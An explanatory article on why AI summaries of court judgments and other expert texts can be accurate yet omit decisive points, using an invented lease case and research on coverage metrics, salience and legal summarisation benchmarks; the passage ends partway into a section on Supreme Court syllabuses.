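# Why plausible AI answers can miss the key points in law and other expert fields

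## How an answer can be accurate and still miss the point

A large language model is a computer program that writes replies to text. Its developers train it on a very large amount of writing until it can estimate which words are likely to come next in almost any passage. They then train it further to give replies that people find helpful. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to summarise court judgments, learn about their rights as tenants or employees, and draft court documents. Doctors and researchers use them for similar work.

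Likely text is often true, which is why language models are useful. But a false or incomplete passage can follow from the preceding text just as naturally as a true and complete one. In a 2025 lecture that Lee quotes in *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority*, the English judge Dame Victoria Sharp described generative AI as a tool for producing "coherent text rather than the 'right' answer". For example, case citations all follow one format, so a model can easily fill it in with a case that does not exist, as the French lawyer Damien Charlotin explained in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

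Fluency is how smoothly a text reads, whatever its content. Anyone can judge fluency at a glance, but judging content in an expert field requires knowing the field. A novice here means a user who does not yet know the field well enough to tell whether an answer is correct and complete.

A text's content can fail through commission errors or omissions. A commission error is something false or unsupported in the text, such as an invented court case. Most researchers call this a hallucination. An omission is the absence of a key point that the source or the problem calls for. A key point is information that an expert would say a summary or answer must contain, because leaving it out changes what the reader should conclude or do.

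Under that definition, an absence counts as an omission only if it would mislead somebody, and experts do not always agree on which absences would. Every summary leaves things out, and should, because unimportant detail may make a text less useful, as Reiter points out in *Dont ignore omissions!*. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a set of test questions about the work of Korean courts, applies the idea to law. It defines omission as failing to include the facts, precedents or provisions that make up the applicable legal standard. An answer can therefore be legally incomplete even when the model adds nothing false. When a user asks a question without supplying a document, omissions have to be judged against the question itself. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), on mental health chatbots, therefore counts missing context, caveats and limitations as omissions,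 as well as missing information that the user asked for.

Researchers have paid far more attention to commission errors than to omissions. Reiter searched the papers from two 2025 conferences on language processing. At one, 96 papers mentioned "hallucination" and none mentioned "omission"; at the other, 64 mentioned "hallucination" and one mentioned "omission". This quick keyword search would have missed work that uses the terms "recall" or "completeness", so the true imbalance is probably smaller. But one of Reiter's students was evaluating language models on a legal task with a company at the time, and the company thought omissions were its biggest problem.

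### One judgment and its parts

One invented judgment can explain a few legal terms that come up often in this subject. A bakery rents a shop for ten years at £24,000 a year. Its lease lets it leave after five years if it gives the landlord six months' notice and owes no rent on the leaving date. The bakery sends its notice by email, pays the last of its rent the day before it leaves, and hands back the keys. The landlord sues for the remaining five years' rent.

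A legal issue is a question of law or fact that a court must answer to decide a dispute. The issue here is whether the lease ended after five years. The rule, or the general standard the court applies, is that a tenant who wants to leave early must do exactly what the lease requires. This lease lets the tenant leave early only if no rent is owing on the day. The judges find that the bakery had paid, so their holding, or decision on the legal question, is that the lease ended and the bakery owes nothing for the remaining years.

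The judges also mention an exception that lets a tenant who owes rent leave if the landlord had told the tenant the wrong amount. The bakery did not need this exception, so it is a remark and not part of the holding, but a later tenant may need it badly. One of the three judges disagrees with the result and writes a dissent saying she would have required notice on paper. A dissent does not decide the case, but a lawyer can use it to see where someone might attack the ruling later.

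Suppose a florist has the same lease on the shop next door and is £300 behind with the rent. The florist reads an accurate summary of the bakery's case, which says that the bakery gave six months' notice by email and moved out after five years, and that the court held that the lease had ended. The florist sends an email, waits six months and moves out, but is liable for another £120,000 because the £300 is still unpaid.

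Under the full rule, the lease ends if the tenant gives notice and owes no rent. Without the second requirement, the rule gives the wrong answer for every tenant in arrears. Every sentence in the summary is still true, because each one reports what happened to the bakery. The florist next door wrongly assumes that the same will happen there, and nothing in the summary prevents that mistake. Leaving out an exception causes the opposite error. A tenant who knows the condition but not the exception may stay and pay rent for five years without needing to.

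For this reason, checking a summary against a list of true facts about the case is a poor test. *TriBench-Ko* requires a summary of a decision to keep the provisions and precedents that the court applied, its findings of fact, and the reasoning that leads to the holding. The florist's summary includes facts and a holding but omits the reasoning that connects them.

### Precision, coverage and weighted coverage

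Three ratios put numbers on this. Precision is the share of a text's statements that are correct:

precision = correct statements / all statements

Coverage, which many papers call recall, is the share of the key points that the text contains:

coverage = key points included / all key points

Weighted coverage gives each key point a weight for its importance, so that an important point counts for more:

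weighted coverage = sum of the weights of the points included / sum of all weights

Suppose a lawyer finds five key points in the invented bakery judgment and gives them the following weights, which are also invented.

| Key point | Weight | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Condition: the tenant must owe no rent on the leaving date, and the bakery owed none | 5 | No |
| Holding: the lease ended after five years | 4 | Yes |
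| Exception: a tenant in arrears may leave if the landlord misstated the debt | 3 | No |
| Notice by email counts | 1 | Yes |
| One judge dissented and would have required paper | 1 | Yes |

A model's summary makes twelve statements. Three give the holding, the point about email and the dissent. The other nine give details such as the parties' names, the rent and the dates. All twelve are true, so precision is 100%. The summary includes three of the five points, so plain coverage is 60%. The weights of all five points add up to 14 and those of the included points to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so weighted coverage is 6/14, or 43%. A reader would also think the case was about email.

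If the summary had twenty more true sentences about the shop, its precision would stay at 100% and its coverage would not change. Adding one wrong date to the original twelve statements would lower precision to 12/13, or 92%, although no tenant would act differently because of it. A two-sentence summary that gives only the condition and the holding has a plain coverage of 40%, lower than the long summary's, but a weighted coverage of 9/14, or 64%. Weighted coverage gives the better ranking, since the short summary would have saved the florist.

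Weighted coverage has its own weakness, because lesser points can add up to the same total as the one that decides the case. If the long summary included the exception, it too would score 9/14, still without the condition. An alert reader might infer the condition from the exception, but someone unfamiliar with leases might well not. A grader who cares about the florist therefore has to check for the deciding point separately.

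Researchers have turned these ratios into automatic procedures. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) retrieve documents on a question and have a language model break them into short, separate facts. An LLM judge, a language model that grades or checks a language model's output, then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience. Salience generally means how important a piece of information is taken to be when choosing what to include, and here it means how central the fact is to the topic. The program subtracts 1 from each rating and divides by 4, which puts both on a scale from 0 to 1, then combines them in chosen proportions to get the fact's weight. A fact with the lowest rating on both scales has a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the weighted score. The judge then marks each fact as covered or not covered, and the program uses these marks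 and the weights to calculate weighted coverage.

Jafari and colleagues count a statement towards precision only if the retrieved evidence supports it, so a true statement lowers the score if the search found no support for it. *LongRecall* (2025), which uses the plain, unweighted ratio, counts a reference fact as covered if one or more statements in the output together entail it, even if the wording differs. Rating facts one at a time probably suits biographies, one of the kinds of text on which Jafari and colleagues tested their method, better than it suits judgments, where the importance of one fact can depend on another. For example, the date of the bakery's last payment seems unimportant to a reader who doesn't know about the condition.

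Precision and coverage ratios also differ in where their denominators come from. For precision, the denominator is the set of statements in the text, which a checker can go through one by one. For coverage, someone must first list what the text should contain. Graders who mark an output item by item against such a list call it a rubric. Reiter notes that writing one takes knowledge of the field and of what the reader needs. Lin, Welch and Seddighzadeh (2026) make the same point about summaries of patient records in *OmitEHR*, where detecting an omission requires knowing which facts in the record are salient. A novice has no such list, and automated checkers overlook omissions too, as *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found for clinical notes.

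### Invented citations and missing points

The best-known failures of AI in law are errors of commission. In *Mata v. Avianca*, which a federal court in New York decided in June 2023, lawyers used ChatGPT to research a personal injury claim against an airline. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

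Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions from around the world, includes a case, with some exceptions, only where a court has found or implied that a party relied on AI-invented material. Goodman, in the Law Society Gazette, gave the total as 1,598 on 9 June 2026. It had reached 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The number of cases per quarter has fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Some of that fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more of the recent cases, but he largely credits better models and tools, and he told Robert that he does not think there are that many cases, all things considered.

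The database cannot show how common omissions are, because it records fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresented authorities. It would not include a filing whose citations were all sound but which left out the decisive exception.

Some commission errors are harder to catch than others. A wholly invented case is the easiest to catch, according to Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents*. A real case cited for something it does not support will pass a search that confirms only that the case exists. In 2026, the European Court of Human Rights found non-existent cases, made-up paragraphs in genuine judgments, and real decisions that plainly contradicted the argument they were meant to support, all in one set of submissions. The court's president barred the lawyer from representing applicants there for two years. Many of the errors were "easily detectable by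 a cursory check of HUDOC", the court's case database, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Romanian lawyer barred for two years from representing applicants* (2026).

Even the subtler of these errors leave a name, a paragraph number or a quotation that anyone with access to the database can look up. In a post that Goodman quotes, David Howorth, a director at the contract software company Avvoka, wrote that a cited rule "either exists or it doesn't". When an answer omits something, a checker has nothing to look up. The florist could have verified all twelve statements in the summary of the bakery case, found them all correct, become more confident as a result, and still lost £120,000.

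The florist could have read the judgment. Alex Smith of the legal software company iManage told Goodman that nobody can identify what an AI tool has left out without going back to the original source. A user can do that with a summary, but it means doing the reading that the summary was supposed to save. Omissions are harder to find when a user describes a problem and asks what to do, because there may be no single document that contains the missing point, and the user would have to know that the point exists to search for it.

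Litigation is a partial remedy. Smith argues that opponents in court tend to find invented citations because they have every reason to look for them. They also have reason to raise an exception that the other side left out. Contracts and other commercial agreements get no such scrutiny at signing. Smith expects AI mistakes there to stay hidden until something goes wrong and somebody has to rely on the document.

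## How a model chooses what to keep in a summary

The summary that misled the florist kept the point about email and dropped the condition about rent. With many older summarising programs, a user could have looked up why. They scored each sentence, for example by how many of the document's frequent words it contained, and copied out the highest-scoring ones. A language model writes a summary one word or part of a word at a time, without listing scores for the document's sentences. Its choice of content is implicit in what it writes, which, as Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Matters to an LLM?*, gives no clear account of what the model treats as important. Researchers have to infer this, mostly from the summaries.

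### Making the summary shorter

In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes, Schlötterer and colleagues (2025) studied what models keep in a summary by varying the word limit. They asked 13 models to summarise the same documents in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. With a tighter limit, a model has to leave something out, and the first things it drops are presumably those it ranks lowest.

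To compare the summaries, they needed a list of things a summary might contain. GPT-4o read a sample of the summaries and proposed questions that most documents of that kind would answer, such as "What was the main intervention used in the study?" A program grouped questions that asked for the same thing, and the researchers merged the remaining duplicates by hand. Another model then answered each question from the full document and split its answer into short, separate claims. Finally, a checking program decided which of those claims each summary supported. The score for a question is:

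score = claims in the answer that the summary supports / all claims in the answer

This is plain coverage, calculated separately for each question. In the paper's notation, it is f(t, s) = (1/|A_t|) × Σ e(a, s), where A_t is the set of claims that answer question t, and e(a, s) is 1 if summary s supports claim a and 0 if it doesn't.

For the bakery judgment, a full answer to "What must a tenant do to leave early?" might make four claims: the tenant must give six months' notice, the notice can go by email, the tenant must owe no rent on the leaving date, and a tenant in arrears may still leave if the landlord misstated the debt. A 10-word summary that gives only the holding scores 0. A 50-word summary that adds the six months' notice and the option to send it by email scores 2/4, or 0.5. A 200-word summary that also adds the condition about owing no rent scores 3/4, or 0.75.

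Trienes and colleagues then average each question's score over all the documents that answer it. If two other lease judgments score 0.75 and 1 at 50 words, the average at that length is (0.5 + 0.75 + 1)/3 = 0.75. The model gives priority to the questions that keep a high average in very short summaries. The method describes a model's general habits well but is a poor guide to any one summary. A 50-word summary that gave the condition and the exception but left out the notice and the email would have saved the florist, yet it would also have scored 0.5, because every claim counts equally.

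The documents were 200 abstracts of randomised medical trials, 185 related-work sections from papers on language processing, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and 90 meeting transcripts. The researchers deliberately chose slightly unusual tasks because models have probably seen few ready-made summaries of such texts in training. None of the texts was legal, so the results can't be used to estimate how often legal summaries go wrong. Other researchers have measured that directly.

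As summaries got longer, the models added information in a clear order. For the medical trials, even 10-word summaries tended to give the focus of the study and the condition it treated. The study design and statistical significance mostly appeared only at 100 words or more. How often a topic came up in the abstracts did not explain this order. Only 26% of the abstracts mentioned adverse effects, for example, but summaries of those abstracts included them fairly consistently.

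Zhou and colleagues found a similar order with a simpler method. They had seven models write ten summaries of each document, from 10 to 100 words long, and scored each word by the share of the ten summaries that contained it. Across 274,330 summaries of news articles, chat messages and French call-centre conversations, names and central events scored highest, supporting details came next, and function words and connectors scored lowest. Legal conditions often depend on connectors such as "unless" and "only if". The ranking suggests that summaries will include the names of the bakery and the landlord before they include what the bakery had to do, although a count of single words can't show whether a summary kept a condition in other words.

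### Comparing the models with experts

Trienes and colleagues recruited 18 experts to rate how important it was for a summary to answer each question, from 1 (leave it out) to 5 (among the first things to include). Three physicians rated the questions about trials, and five people with the relevant background rated each of the other sets. The researchers then measured the correlation between the experts' rankings and the models', which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

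When a model summarised the same documents again, its new ranking of the questions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the old one, but the models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.24 with the experts' ratings. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached 0.35.

The first of these numbers is less impressive than it looks, because Trienes and colleagues also tested a program that picked sentences at random until it reached the word limit, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.92 between runs. Each score is an average over many documents, so most of the random variation cancels out, and topics that take up a lot of space appear consistently. On individual claims, two summaries by the same model agreed at about 0.75 to 0.80, on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A user who asks for a second summary will therefore get much the same priorities,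 with some differences in the details.

The random program also came close to the models in agreement with the experts, at 0.22. The averages don't show the large differences between the four kinds of text.

| Kind of text | Experts with each other | Models with experts (average) | Random sentences with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Medical trial abstracts | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
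| Related work in language processing | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Astrophysics discussions | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.11 |

The models did best on meetings. The four models with separate figures scored between 0.51 and 0.59, so they agreed with the experts almost as well as the experts agreed with each other. In astrophysics, the experts agreed so little that no summary could have matched all their choices. The medical result is the worrying one because the physicians agreed with each other a fair amount, yet the models on average matched them no better than randomly chosen sentences did. Of the six models with separate figures, only GPT-4o-mini beat random selection, by 0.34 to 0.31.

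The models' summaries scored lower on two questions the physicians rated highly than on one they rated low. All three physicians gave 5 out of 5 to the question of which significant statistical results a trial reported, but the summaries scored 2.5 on the same scale. One reason the physicians gave for their rating was that this is the main outcome they look for. They also gave 5 to the comparison between the treated group and the control group, where the summaries scored 3.2. The summaries scored 4.6 on the study's implications and recommendations, but the physicians rated those at only 2.0 on average, and one said readers should draw the implications themselves.

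Trienes and colleagues took these scores from the 200-word summaries of abstracts that averaged only 290 words. The models therefore left out much of the statistical detail even with room for about two-thirds of the text. A physician reading such a summary would learn what the treatment was and what the researchers recommended, but could easily miss how strong the evidence was.

### When experts disagree about what matters

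The definition of a key point rests on expert judgement, so disagreement among experts is a problem for the definition as well as the experiment. Five astrophysicists rated the question of which challenges or limitations a study identified, and their ratings were 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5. The one who gave it 5 said that limitations form the main body of a discussion section. One who gave it 1 thought that only someone interested in the full paper would need that much detail, so the two seem to have had different readers in mind.

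Experts can agree on some of the key points even when their overall agreement is low. The physicians' rankings had a correlation of only 0.46, yet all three gave the top score to the statistical results, the comparison between groups, the main outcome and the treatment. The subjectivity of importance therefore doesn't excuse a model that leaves out one of these. A sensible test of omissions would start with the points that experts unanimously consider important and treat the rest as matters of judgement.

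There are other reasons to be cautious about the figure of 0.24. The experts were told to imagine a stand-alone summary for a typical reader in their field, while the models were told only to summarize the document within a word limit. Some of the gap may therefore come from the prompt, and a user who says who the summary is for might get a better one. The experts also rated types of information in general, with one example answer for each, rather than what mattered in a particular document. Trienes and colleagues warn that people's ratings may differ from the choices they would make when writing a summary. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and today's are much stronger.

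### Asking a model what is important

A user might try to avoid these problems by asking the model which points are most important. Trienes and colleagues tested this too, by giving models almost the same rating task as the experts. The models' ratings had an average correlation of only 0.33 with the priorities in their own summaries. The ratings also varied between attempts, with an average correlation of 0.45, although GPT-4o reached 0.76.

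The better models' stated ratings were closer to the experts' than their summaries were. On the three kinds of text with both figures, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the experts' at about 0.49 on average, and its summaries at about half that. For the question about a trial's statistical results, the paper reports a stated model rating of 4.0, compared with 2.5 for the summaries and 5 for the physicians. This suggests that asking for the statistics, or for the conditions and exceptions in a judgment, could be worthwhile. A model's list of what matters is therefore poor evidence of what its summary contains.

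Newer models still give inconsistent answers when asked which parts of a document best describe it. *The Sum of All Summaries* (Ai, Thronson and colleagues, 2026) introduced PropAlign, a method for scoring the importance of single clauses. The researchers tested it on 32 documents of 16 kinds, including courtroom transcripts. When they asked GPT-5.6-terra and Claude Sonnet 5 to pick the units that best described a document, the models' agreement was 0.464, where 1 means identical choices and 0 means no overlap. Agreement rose to 0.716 when they supplied a summary and asked which clauses had contributed to it. Giving the models one worked example raised the two figures to 0.638 and 0.767.

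PropAlign infers a clause's importance from how many summaries use it, instead of asking for importance directly. It finds the clauses in a document that contributed to each of five summaries, then scores every clause from 0 to 5 by the number of summaries that used it. Two people who did the matching by hand had an agreement score of about 0.70. Given a worked example, Claude Sonnet 5 did as well as they did at finding clauses used in at least one summary, but it was less accurate than people at matching clauses to a particular summary.

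The experiment also shows how few points a model may offer when asked only for the important ones. About 74% of the clauses that GPT-5.6-terra picked had contributed to at least one of five summaries written by people. But it picked only 16% of all the clauses that had contributed, which rose to 45% with a worked example. The comparison puts the model at a disadvantage, since five people together will use more of a document than anyone would list as essential, and the researchers had turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning to save money.

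Ai and colleagues say that their work "presupposes, rather than proves" that summaries are the right measure of importance. This assumption matters a great deal in an expert field. If all five summaries of the bakery judgment leave out the condition about rent, the condition scores 0. The people who wrote the summaries for PropAlign might well have included it, but someone who saves effort by having a model write all five could get the same omission each time, and the score of 0 would then be very stable.

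There is also evidence that recent models choose well. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) used 120 web documents, each highlighted by at least 12 people. GPT-5.4 ranked the sentences in each document by importance, and the top 20% were kept. This selection included 38.4% of the sentences that readers had highlighted most, against 19.9% of other sentences of similar length and position in the same document, an advantage of about 0.20. A word-counting method from 1958 had about half that advantage on the same documents. On the 92 documents that allowed a comparison with one human reader, the advantage was 0.182 for the reader, 0.184 for GPT-5.4 and 0.230 for Claude Opus 5.

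Nakayashiki and Watanabe work for Glasp, the company behind the highlighting tool, but they report their own withdrawn claims and failed checks in unusual detail. They say their result seems to contradict that of Trienes and colleagues, and they leave the conflict unresolved. Newer models may partly explain it. The prompt may also be part of the explanation, because the advantage fell by about half when the models were asked which sentences readers would highlight instead of which were important to keep.

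The readers also differed, since Nakayashiki and Watanabe's were ordinary people reading pages they had chosen, and Trienes and colleagues' were specialists. A model could pick the same points as ordinary readers and still miss the ones specialists consider important. Someone who knows nothing about leases, for example, might highlight the sentence saying the bakery won and pass over the one about rent. The highlighting result is therefore encouraging for general reading, but it doesn't show whether models keep the points an expert would insist on.

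### Where the point sits in a long document

A model may use some parts of a long text more than others. Researchers have known since 2023 that language models find information more easily at the beginning or end of their input than in the middle. For answering questions, this problem has become much smaller. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer, and moved that document between five positions. In English, GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by only 2.1 percentage points between its best and worst positions. In earlier work, GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped by more than 20 points when the right document was in the middle. Some gaps remain in other languages, such as 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Letting a model reason at length before answering made its accuracy more even across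 positions.

Summarizing is harder for a model than answering a question, because no question specifies what to look for. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) tested summarizing with 150 novels. It compared Wikipedia's plot summaries with summaries by nine models, using another model to match each sentence to the chapters it described. The human summaries covered the novels fairly evenly, but most of the models gave extra weight to the ending. This tendency was stronger in larger models, and when a model had the full text than when it had only the title and author and relied on its training.

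The best models' summaries lean only slightly more toward the end of a novel than people's do. On a scale where 0 is the start of the novel and 1 is the end, summary sentences described events at an average position of 0.54 for people and 0.57 for both GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human summaries left out 22% of chapters altogether, compared with 17% for GPT 5.4, 24% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than 40% for several small models. GPT 5.4 covered more chapters than people partly because its summaries were longer. A summary can also mention a chapter but leave out its most important event.

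Hicke and colleagues also measured attention in one small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, as it summarised four of the novels. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the next word. For 63% of the summary sentences, the chapter that received the most attention was one the sentence described. The figure was about 90% for the shortest novel and about 30% for the longest, which had 51 chapters. A model that draws on the wrong chapters could easily lose details, though the researchers did not test whether changing the attention would improve the summaries.

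The direction of the bias depends on the task. Ai and colleagues found that models matching clauses to summaries made the most errors in the first third of documents, although the researchers had expected them to neglect the middle. When a model summarises several documents, their order can matter too. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes an experiment in which Olabisi and Agrawal sorted tweets by dialect before asking for a summary. The summaries could favour whichever group came first.

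If a model gave extra weight to the end of a judgment, its summary would probably keep the holding, because the court usually gives its decision there. But it could miss the condition that explains the decision, which may be thirty pages earlier. Nobody has shown that the results for novels carry over to judgments, which have headings and numbered paragraphs and often repeat their main points.

### What training has to do with it

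A model's priorities in summarizing come at least partly from training. Zhou and colleagues built a small program that used a model's internal activity while it read a document to predict which words its summaries would keep. The predictions were generally best when the program used the middle-to-late stages, or layers, of the model's computation. They became clearly worse when the researchers replaced everything the model had learned with random numbers, so the trained model must carry information about which words it will keep. Zhou and colleagues did not alter that information to see whether the summaries changed, so they have not shown that the model uses it to choose.

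Researchers can still only guess why training would favour names and recommendations over statistics and conditions. One theory is that models learn patterns from their training texts, such as the inverted pyramid structure of news reports, which puts the most important facts first. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) reports that Coelho and colleagues gave this as one reason why search models favour the beginnings of web pages, but those models retrieve documents rather than write summaries. The theory also doesn't easily explain why models give extra weight to the endings of novels, unless they learn a separate pattern for stories.

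The later stage of training, in which developers reward replies that people like, may also favour summaries that read well to someone who hasn't studied the source. Such a person would rarely notice a missing condition. This explanation is plausible, but none of the experiments on summaries described here tested it. Trienes and colleagues leave open how training shapes what a model treats as important. To find out, researchers would need to train similar models on different texts or with different rewards and compare what their summaries leave out.

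### Summarising a summary

Some omissions have a simple explanation: the text has already been cut once. In *LLMs Make Legal Advice Lossy* (2025), the lawyer Kyle Mitchell writes that some of his clients paste his advice into a chatbot and read its summary instead. He compares the result to an image file that has lost detail to save space, which keeps the overall impression but looks blurred up close.

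Mitchell's advice to clients is already a summary of the law. He rarely copies out statutes or judgments, and looks for the shortest general statement that is safe for the decision the client has to make. In his copyright example, "authors own the rights in their works" is accurate but dangerous advice for many businesses, because in practice the rights usually end up with an employer or client, either by law or under a contract. That rule has exceptions too. Only some kinds of commissioned work can count as "work made for hire", and some creators can end old deals after 35 years. The 35-year rule is trivia for some clients, but it belongs in the summary when it could decide who owns a valuable work.

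A chatbot that receives only the advice has no information about what Mitchell considered and left out, and may have none about the client beyond what the advice mentions. It therefore has no good way to tell that he kept one exception out of five because this client needed it. Careful advice also contains much less padding than ordinary documents, so further cuts are more likely to remove something important. Trienes and colleagues' experiment measured the same problem in summaries of medical trials. An abstract is already the researchers' own summary of their paper, and when models shortened it again, they lost much of what the physicians most wanted.

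Chatbots also change the wording. Mitchell sometimes teaches clients a term such as "right of first refusal" or "derivative work" so that they can search for it and use it with other people. A chatbot may replace the term with a paraphrase, so the client first sees it in a later message. He has seen this cause clients to misunderstand later messages, which he wrote assuming they had read the earlier ones.

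These are one lawyer's observations. Researchers have measured how often models drop qualifiers when they summarize science, but Mitchell doesn't say how often his clients miss an exception, and he can't always tell when a client has used a chatbot. He doesn't think clients are wrong to want shorter advice. He plans to write more briefly and plainly, and to ask clients to tell him when they are reading a chatbot's version.

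## What AI summaries of legal material leave out

The file of one lawsuit can be longer than several novels. It contains the complaint, motions, the judge's orders and sometimes a settlement, and a later document can reverse an earlier decision. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) compared models' summaries of such files with legal experts' summaries to see how much of the experts' content the models included.

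### Whole case files

The 100 cases came from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a website where legal experts summarise US civil rights lawsuits. The experts spend one to four hours on each summary. Most of the cases began in 2025, so the models are unlikely to have seen the summaries in training. The files ranged from about 32,000 to 512,000 tokens (words or parts of words), with 20 cases at each of five lengths. Twelve models each summarised every file.

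Dou and colleagues scored the summaries against a checklist of 26 items that experts designed for an earlier project. The items include the filing date, the parties, what each side asked for, the court's rulings, any appeals, the terms of a settlement and the facts behind the claims. The prompt included the whole checklist with definitions, which is more help than most users would give the models, and asked for a summary that was not "excessively long".

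An LLM judge first reads the model's summary and the expert's summary separately. For each item, it lists the values that each summary gives, with the supporting text. It then compares the two lists. An item with a single value, such as the filing date, scores 1 if the two summaries agree, 0.5 if one gives everything in the other and more, and 0 if they differ. For an item with several values, the judge pairs the ones that mean the same thing, and a program combines precision and coverage into one number:

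F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

Suppose an expert's summary of the bakery judgment lists three values under "court rulings": the lease ended, notice by email counts, and a tenant must owe no rent on the leaving date. A model's summary lists only the first two. Its precision is 2/2 and its coverage is 2/3, so it gets a high score of 0.8 on that item, even though relying on it would have cost the florist £120,000. The program calculates the overall result by pooling the values from all 26 items, so an item with many values counts for more, but a value that decides the case gets no extra weight.

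Precision also has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere. It is the share of the model's values that match the expert's summary, so a true statement lowers it if the expert left that point out. In one case, immigration officers had detained a Palestinian woman, and a magistrate judge in Texas recommended her release. The expert's summary gives the judge's reasons, including that the court had jurisdiction over part of her challenge and that she was likely to win. Gemini 2.5 Pro's summary is almost exactly as long but gives the recommendation without these reasons. However, the expert's summary stops on 1 July 2025, while Gemini's continues to 16 July, when the district judge sent the matter back to the magistrate judge because of new issues. That later event is important to anyone following the case, but including it would lower Gemini's precision.

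The table gives the results for eight of the twelve models, in percentages. The shortest files have about 32,000 tokens and the longest about 512,000.

| Model | Precision | Coverage | Coverage, shortest files | Coverage, longest files | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6 | 55.3 | 63.6 | 47.9 | 476 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.4 | 59.3 | 64.6 | 50.7 | 559 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.6 | 53.5 | 63.3 | 41.9 | 695 |
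| Claude Opus 4.1 | 62.4 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 41.9 | 586 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.3 | 49.4 | 57.5 | 39.8 | 712 |
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 58.1 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 943 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 61.5 | 49.2 | 58.9 | 37.2 | 391 |
| Gemma3 27B | 64.7 | 37.8 | 50.2 | 24.1 | 270 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best combined score, an F1 of 59.1, but its summaries left out almost half of the values in the experts' summaries. Ten of the twelve models had higher precision than coverage, by about 10 to 29 points. Dou and colleagues conclude that models omit key information more often than they invent it. This is probably right, and the gap may be wider than measured, because some of the mismatches that lowered precision were true details.

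Coverage fell as the files got longer, while precision mostly held steady or rose. Length limits explain part of the fall. The experts wrote 470 words on average for the shortest files and 1,339 for the longest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro went only from 405 to 560. The prompt's warning against excessive length may have widened this gap. But longer summaries did not always cover more. GPT-4.1 wrote about 150 words more than Gemini 2.5 Flash on average, but its coverage was 10 points lower.

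Most of the models could not take in the longest files, so the researchers cut text from the end of every document until the file fitted. These cuts could easily have removed the decision at the end of an order. But the two Gemini models and GPT-4.1 received the complete files, and their coverage still fell by 14 to 18 points between the shortest files and the longest.

### The items that models lose most

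Scores on individual items varied widely around the average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 on the filing date, 0.83 on whether the case was a class action and 0.80 on the judge's name, but 0.12, 0.11 and 0.00 on three items about settlements. The five best models all scored above 0.6 on basic case information, the legal basis of the claims and the judge. They scored about 0.4 to 0.5 on court rulings, court orders that impose lasting duties, and the facts behind the claims. They scored below 0.2 on related cases, settlements and the work of court-appointed monitors, who check that a defendant is complying.

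The settlement may matter more than anything else in the file to a reader who wants to know how a lawsuit ended. But only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms and only 15 had information about monitoring, so the exact scores for these items are uncertain. Dou and colleagues point out that this information usually appears near the end of the documents, while the names of the parties recur throughout. Items with several values are also harder because the model has to collect them from different documents and choose which to include.

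The researchers then had a model go through each file in pieces of 16,000 tokens, answering a separate question for each checklist item and updating a running list. Coverage was 28 points higher on average than in the summaries by the five best models. The gain was 46 points for related cases and 37 for settlements, but only 14 for basic case information. So the files contained the information, and models could find it when asked for it specifically.

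The comparison somewhat favors the method, because a running list has no word limit and a summary does. The list also accumulates mistakes, since a wrong value from one piece tends to remain until the end. In a related test on 40 cases, one model using this method filled in 188 of 1,040 entries that the expert's summary had left empty. GPT-4.1, which read each file in one go, filled in 107.

Models and experts agreed much less on facts outside the checklist. About 78% of the experts' summaries contained facts that fitted none of the 26 items. GPT-4.1 matched these facts best, scoring 17 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 7. Some of the facts are trivial, such as a statement that the case is closed. Even so, the low scores suggest that much of the models' success on the other items came from having the checklist in the prompt.

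The LLM judges make mistakes too. Students corrected the judges' lists of values for 40 long summaries, and the best freely available model scored 69 out of 100 for agreement with the corrected lists. The students scored about 84 for agreement with each other, but that figure may be inflated because they all started from the same GPT-5 draft. The judges' mistakes probably lower every model's score, so the differences between models and between items are more trustworthy than the percentages.

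### Supreme Court opinions

Dou and colleagues treated the experts' summaries as the standard, while *CaseSumm* (Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues, 2025) compared human summaries with the models'. The human summaries were syllabuses, the official summaries that the US Supreme Court issues with its opinions. A lawyer employed by the Court writes them and the justices approve them. The researchers collected about 25,600 pairs of opinions and syllabuses from 1815 to 2019 and used them to test two models, both now old. These were GPT-4 Turbo, from late 2023, and Mistral 7B, a small model that the researchers trained further on 5,455 of the pairs.

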